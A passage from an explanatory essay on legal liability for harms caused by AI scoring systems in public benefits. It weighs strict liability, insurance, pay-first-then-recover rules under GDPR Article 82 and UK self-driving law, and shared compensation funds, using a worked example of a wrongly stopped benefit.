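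This fits the division of control in the benefit case quite well. The agency would pay when its officials had no time to find a duplicate wage in the payslips, and the software company would pay when a bad proxy misled even a careful official. But the model has only three kinds of party, so it does not show how a data collector or an authorising institution would respond. The victim also might not know whom to sue until a dispute about the operator's negligence was settled.

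### Insurance and fairness

A single liable party can buy one insurance policy for the whole loss. In a chain, up to five parties may each insure against the same accident, and their insurers may spend money arguing over how much each owes. But an insurer that covers only the agency may know little about how the software company tests its model, which would make it hard to set the right premium.

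AI mistakes can also affect many people at once. A motor insurer can rely on most of its customers not crashing on the same day, but a faulty scoring model may stop thousands of people's benefits in a week. Private insurers may therefore charge high premiums or set low payout limits. A government can cover such losses from its own budget, but a small firm that must have insurance to use an AI system may not be able to afford the premiums.

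Many people would consider it unfair that the agency pays £70,000 for 35% of the fault, or £60,000 if you count the official's share as the agency's own and spread the missing shares. Supporters of strict liability answer that the woman was not at fault. The agency chose the system and can insure against losses or choose better suppliers, but she could do neither.

*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, also argues on moral grounds that even reasonable people wrong others when they hand the task of taking care to a technology that cannot care about anyone. On this view, the agency owes the woman compensation for delegating the decision, even if it chose and tested the system well.

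The argument is strongest when a system acts alone. It is less clear when an official with enough time makes the decision and uses the score as one piece of evidence, because a person has considered the woman's case. It also does not explain why the agency should pay for a minister's mistake, which had nothing to do with delegating care to a machine. The better reason for making the agency pay for that mistake is practical, since the woman would otherwise have to pay for it herself.

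### Paying first and dividing the fault afterwards

A hybrid would have one party pay the victim's claim and use the chain for everything after that. Britain's law on self-driving cars already works like this, as does Article 82 of the GDPR when several organisations are responsible for the same unlawful use of someone's data. Each organisation is liable to the victim for the entire damage, and one that pays in full can recover the others' shares. If the agency and the payroll-data firm were both responsible for processing the inaccurate wage record, the woman could collect the full amount from the agency.

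The weakness is that the second stage may never happen. Once the agency has paid, it may prefer to settle quietly with its supplier rather than bring a lawsuit that exposes its own mistakes. The public would then not get the kind of detailed account that Cahoo produced and Bauserman did not.

A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring the payer to investigate each successful claim and publish the cause. It could also give the payer a right to the supplier's test records and forbid large suppliers from excluding recourse in their standard terms. Such rules cost money, so it would make sense to limit them to serious losses or mistakes that affect many people.

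The legislature would also have to decide who bears the shares of parties that are insolvent or immune. If the agency always bears them, a solvent supplier gains whenever another one goes bankrupt. If the agency and the suppliers share the loss, a supplier pays for failures it may have had no power to prevent. In the benefit case, sharing the loss seems fairer for the insolvent firm's 10%, because both remaining parties chose to work with its data. The minister's 15% should stay with the agency, since the minister and the agency both belong to the state.

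### A shared fund

Another option is to spread these missing shares across everyone who uses or sells similar systems. In the UK, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured drivers, using money from motor insurers. The United States has a fund for people injured by certain vaccines, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. New Zealand has a much broader public scheme. It has covered injuries from almost every kind of accident since 1974, and people generally cannot sue for compensation for those injuries.

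A fund for AI could pay the woman £100,000 and then claim £45,000 from the agency and £30,000 from the software company. The fund's members would cover the £25,000 that nobody could collect. Alternatively, she could sue under several liability and ask the fund only for the missing £25,000. The fund would then cost less to run, but she would have to go through the lawsuit first.

Funds work best when the harm is easy to define. A vaccine programme can list the injuries it covers, but AI systems can cause harms ranging from a car crash to a stopped benefit, and each kind of harm would need its own rules on who qualifies. New Zealand's scheme covers personal injury, so it would not normally pay for rent left unpaid after a benefit is stopped.

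A fund also weakens the incentive to be careful if every member pays the same. Suppose 100 agencies use similar scoring systems that cause £2 million of uncollected losses a year. With a flat levy, each would pay £20,000, and an agency that prevented £100,000 of those losses would reduce its own bill by only £1,000. The fund could charge a higher levy to agencies with more wrongful stops, but it would need reliable figures for how many of each agency's decisions were wrong. Michigan had no such figure for MiDAS until it reviewed more than 62,000 cases.
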